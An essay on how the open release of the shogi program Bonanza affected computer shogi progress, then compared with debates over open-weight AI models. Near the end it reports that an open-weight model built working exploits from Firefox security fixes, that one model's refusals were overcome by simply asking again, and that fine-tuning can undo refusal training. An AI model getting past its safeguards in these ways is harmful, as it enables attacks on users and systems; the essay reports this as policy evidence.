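None of the three programs that beat professionals in 2013 was registered as using Bonanza's code, and the one program that almost certainly did use it drew its game. At least two of the three winners used the published method. But registration covers only the code a program contains, so a developer could have learned from Hoki's source and written something new without having to declare anything.

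### From Bonanza's second title to the Meijin

Two weeks after Miura's defeat, Bonanza won the championship for the second time. It finished level with Ponanza and GPS Shogi on five wins and two losses and took first place on tiebreak. GPS Shogi would have been champion if it had beaten Bonanza in the last round, but it ran out of time in a winning position. In *An Account of the 23rd World Computer Shogi Championship*, Hoki (2013) acknowledged that in each of his two title wins, Bonanza had won one game from a losing position because the other program malfunctioned.

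In the 2014 Denō-sen, the programs won four games and lost one, although each had to run on a single six-core processor. The developers could not change their programs after the qualifying tournament, and the professionals could practise against them. Masayuki Toyoshima, who beat YSS, was the only professional to win. The professionals won the 2015 match three games to two. One of the programs they beat was Apery, which appears with the Bonanza library in *The 25th World Computer Shogi Championships*, that spring's applicant list.

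Ponanza won its game in both years. From 2014, Yamamoto also had it play against itself to find better weights than professional games could provide. With this reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from the results of its own play, Ponanza no longer had to rely on human moves, as the Bonanza method did. In 2015 it won all seven games in the championship final, which no program had done for ten years, and kept the title in 2016.

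For its last two years, the Denō-sen was a two-game match between one professional and one program. Ponanza beat Takayuki Yamasaki twice in 2016, with eight hours a side. In 2017 it faced Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin, a title that ranks with the Ryūō. Ponanza won both games, on 1 April and 20 May, which brought its Denō-sen record against professionals to seven wins and no losses.

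## How much did the source release add, and does the lesson carry over to AI models?

Hoki opened up Bonanza in three steps: the free program in 2005, the paper on its learning method in 2006 and the source code in 2009. The free program gave other programmers a strong opponent and, once it won the championship, proof that full-width search and learned weights could work in shogi, but it did not show them how to build either. The paper explained the learning method to programmers who could turn a mathematical description into a working program. The code helped people who lacked the skill or time to do that.

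### Gekisashi and the published method

Tsuruoka writes that he kept Gekisashi's handmade evaluation function because he had grown attached to it over years of work and feared that automatic learning would remove the program's individual style of play. He normally cared little about final placings, because a seven-game final depends so much on luck. But when Gekisashi won only two games in 2009 and came sixth, he saw a clear difference in the quality of play. The leading programs made moves that he could have taken for a professional's, and they were far better than Gekisashi at evaluating how well the pieces were working.

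Grimbergen reports that Gekisashi had already tried the Bonanza method without success, but Tsuruoka mentions no such attempt. Both accounts could be right if the team ran an experiment and dropped it. Either way, Gekisashi and YSS had switched to learned weights by the end of May 2010.

Tsuruoka resumed serious work in the autumn of 2009 and first tried to make training faster. To find out which features helped, he had to add one, retrain all the weights and test the result, over and over, which was hardly practical when each run took weeks. Tsuruoka, whose main research was in language processing, changed the weights after every single position instead of going through all of them first, as the Bonanza method does. He used an algorithm called the averaged perceptron, with this update:

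w ← w + φ(t₁) − (1/|M|) Σ φ(tⱼ), summed over the moves j in M.

Here t₁ is the position at the end of the searched line that begins with the professional's move, and φ(t) lists the features in position t. M is the set of alternatives that the program rates too highly. The update adds the features of the professional's line and subtracts the average features of those alternatives. If M is empty, the weights don't change.

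The professional's move had to beat each alternative by a margin, which rose from about a tenth of a pawn in the opening to nearly three pawns in the endgame, where any move but the right one is often a blunder. To save time, the program compared the professional's move with 16 randomly chosen legal moves. It went through 30,000 professional games once, and Tsuruoka then averaged all the weights it had held during training to make the result less sensitive to noise. Training took about eight hours with a basic search depth of six moves, while other programmers commonly used two. Tsuruoka hoped that the deeper search would also help the program find what a professional gained from a sacrifice.

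Tsuruoka estimates that Gekisashi had gained about 400 rating points by the May 2010 championship, which it won, and that perhaps 300 of them came from learning. In earlier years he had been delighted with a gain of 100. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games. Tsuruoka could follow the total gain on floodgate, but the split between learning and other improvements is his guess.

Tsuruoka refers readers to Hoki's 2006 paper for the method, and to explanations by Kaneko and by Yasushi Tanase, who wrote Tanase Shogi. Tanase's article appeared in August 2008, five months before the source release. Tsuruoka may also have read Hoki's code, but he does not cite it, and he wrote a different training algorithm. His account and the 2009 championship, where most of the leading teams had written their own versions of the method, suggest that the strongest teams needed the paper much more than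 the code.

### What the code added

The code mattered more to programmers with less time or mathematical background. Grimbergen, for example, had read the papers but could not program the method until he saw the code. His case fits Takizawa's judgement that libraries made entry easier and quickly raised the standard of play, but Takizawa does not try to separate the effect of the code from that of the method or of faster computers.

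The list of champions gives his view some support. Bonkras, which won in 2011, was a Bonanza derivative. Apery listed the Bonanza library in 2012, when it passed the first stage of the championship but went out in the second. In 2013 it came ninth in the second stage, one place short of the final, and in 2014 it won the title on tiebreak ahead of Ponanza. Its developer's own work may explain much of that rise, and seven games are a rough test of strength, but the code evidently helped strong entrants as well as weaker ones. Shibaura Shogi, which used the library, had already beaten Gekisashi in the second stage in 2010. Gekisashi had begun an attack that professionals also considered favourable, but the defence that refuted it came 37 moves later, and Gekisashi could search only twenty-odd moves ahead.

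Hoki benefited too. His 2010 entry, Bonanza Feliz, used the kind of voting that Monju's team had built on his code, according to *大規模クラスタシステムでの実行* (Tanaka and Kaneko, 2010), a report on running GPS Shogi on a cluster.

The paper probably accounts for most of the jump in 2009 and 2010, while the code widened the competition and contributed to at least two later titles.

### Computers, floodgate and chess

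Faster computers explain little of the improvement in 2009 because, as Kaneko noted, the hardware had hardly changed. Hardware mattered more in 2010, when GPS Shogi ran on 314 machines, 307 of them iMacs. In a trial, excluding games affected by a bug, the cluster won 13 games in a row against its own fastest server. That streak would be unlikely unless the cluster was at least 200 rating points stronger.

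The cluster still finished third in the championship, behind Gekisashi, which ran on a single eight-core machine, although the cluster won the game between them. Against Bonkras, it spoiled a good position with a rook move because it had not searched that line deeply enough. The fastest server chose a different move when it searched alone for a minute.

Floodgate made it much easier to tell whether a change had helped. Grimbergen had previously relied on one program, K-Shogi, as his main test opponent. On floodgate a program could play nearly 50 games a day against a variety of opponents, and the server hosted 50,620 games in 2008, before the source release. After fifty games against equal opponents, a program's rating is still uncertain by about 100 points either way, but a week's games bring that below 40. A programmer could detect in a week a gain that used to count as a good year's progress.

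Shogi programmers also took much of their search from chess. Tord Romstad, a chess programmer, proposed the protocol that let shogi programs work with different user interfaces, modelled on the one used in chess. This borrowing weakens the case that Bonanza's code was the main cause of progress, but not the case for open release in general, because two of the chess programs they borrowed from, Crafty and Stockfish, also had public source code.

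GPS Shogi's code was open from the start, but it did not transform the field. In its first championship, in 2003, the program was still moving its king to the front line alone. Bonanza was much stronger than that when Hoki released its code.

Ratings of the same programs on the same hardware before and after January 2009 would be better evidence than championship results of whether progress sped up. Tsuruoka's figures are a partial substitute. They show that Gekisashi's jump came after it switched to learned weights. It made that switch more than half a year after the code was released and about three years after the paper was published.

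### The argument over open AI models

The debate about openness in AI is older than today's open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. He thought that in the longer run, sharing code and science could leave competitors so close that a developer who paused to make a system safer would lose the race. Openness about safety techniques seemed beneficial to him in both the short and long run.

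The record allows a comparison with Bonanza, but nobody in this debate appears to have cited the program.

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by a few months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the earlier leading model's. The researchers warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. The newest estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1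 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

The lag seems to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks with no active defenders. In one of them, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Lee and Barry (2026) report a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

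These figures measure how soon a capability becomes downloadable, not whether open release makes the leading companies advance faster. It may slow them down. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, in July 2026 that cheap open models cut the leading companies' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, which slows work at the frontier. He also expects the models' low prices and customisability to speed up the use of AI across the economy. Lambert welcomes both effects, but he sees serious risks in releasing the weights of a model that is alone at the frontier, and he thinks the lag gives society time to prepare.

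The other benefits AISI lists are that users can run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and that researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. It objects that release is permanent. A developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model while it is closed, but not once other people have copies.

The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a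 week and a hospital can't. He opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly.

### How far the comparison holds

The two cases are most alike in how ideas spread. Lambert traces the example of Gated DeltaNet, a design that grew largely out of academic work and came out in late 2024. By mid-2026, several companies were using related designs in large models, including Moonshot AI in Kimi K3. As with Hoki's paper, the teams that gained most could write their own versions. The cases are also alike in that Hoki's program was strong but no longer champion when he released it, and open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones.

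Training a large AI model takes far more computation than training a shogi evaluation function. Hoki and Kaneko could train their largest evaluation function in a week on one workstation, and Tsuruoka could train his overnight. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for one high-end AI chip, that would take about 460 years. A hobbyist therefore could not do with Moonshot's full training code what Grimbergen did in his evenings with Hoki's.

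Shogi also had about forty entrants pursuing one goal, and a game between two programs has a clear result. AI models have many uses, and companies can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work, so it is harder to tell whether a release has raised the general level. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this tuning more than their closed rivals, which is one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short.

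Shogi is also weak evidence for or against Lambert's argument that open models reduce investment. By 2009 the championship had been losing money for several years and had trouble finding sponsors, but about as many programmers entered as before. They did not need billions to build their next program, so there was little investment for free code to discourage.

The largest difference between Bonanza and AI models is the potential for misuse. A stronger shogi program might help someone cheat in an online game. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Safeguards built into the models offered little protection in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers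 overcame this by asking again a few times. Bonanza's release caused almost no harm of this kind, so it can't show whether the benefits of a release outweigh such harm.

### Training code and weights

Hoki also included the learning code, which gave programmers more of what they needed to rebuild his system than most AI companies release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open AI releases supplied all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, says that outsiders cannot test, reproduce or challenge a company's work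 without the training data.

Hoki apparently left out his training games too, but this mattered little because other teams had collected tens of thousands of game records themselves. Outsiders would find it much harder to assemble the training data of a large AI model, and they would still have to pay for the computing. *Redefining “Open” in Platform- and AI-Mediated Innovation* (2026) makes the related argument that people formed their idea of openness around source code, while much of the value in AI lies in data and trained models.

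SPEAR's jump with Hoki's newer file showed that trained weights were already valuable in shogi. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model gets the same kind of shortcut, and can continue training it on new examples for much less than the original run cost. AISI notes that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests by further training it this way. Weights alone may therefore be enough to spread a capability. They are less help to someone who wants to improve the training itself, as Tsuruoka did when he cut it from weeks to a night. He needed a clear account of how the method worked, which Hoki's paper had provided in 2006.
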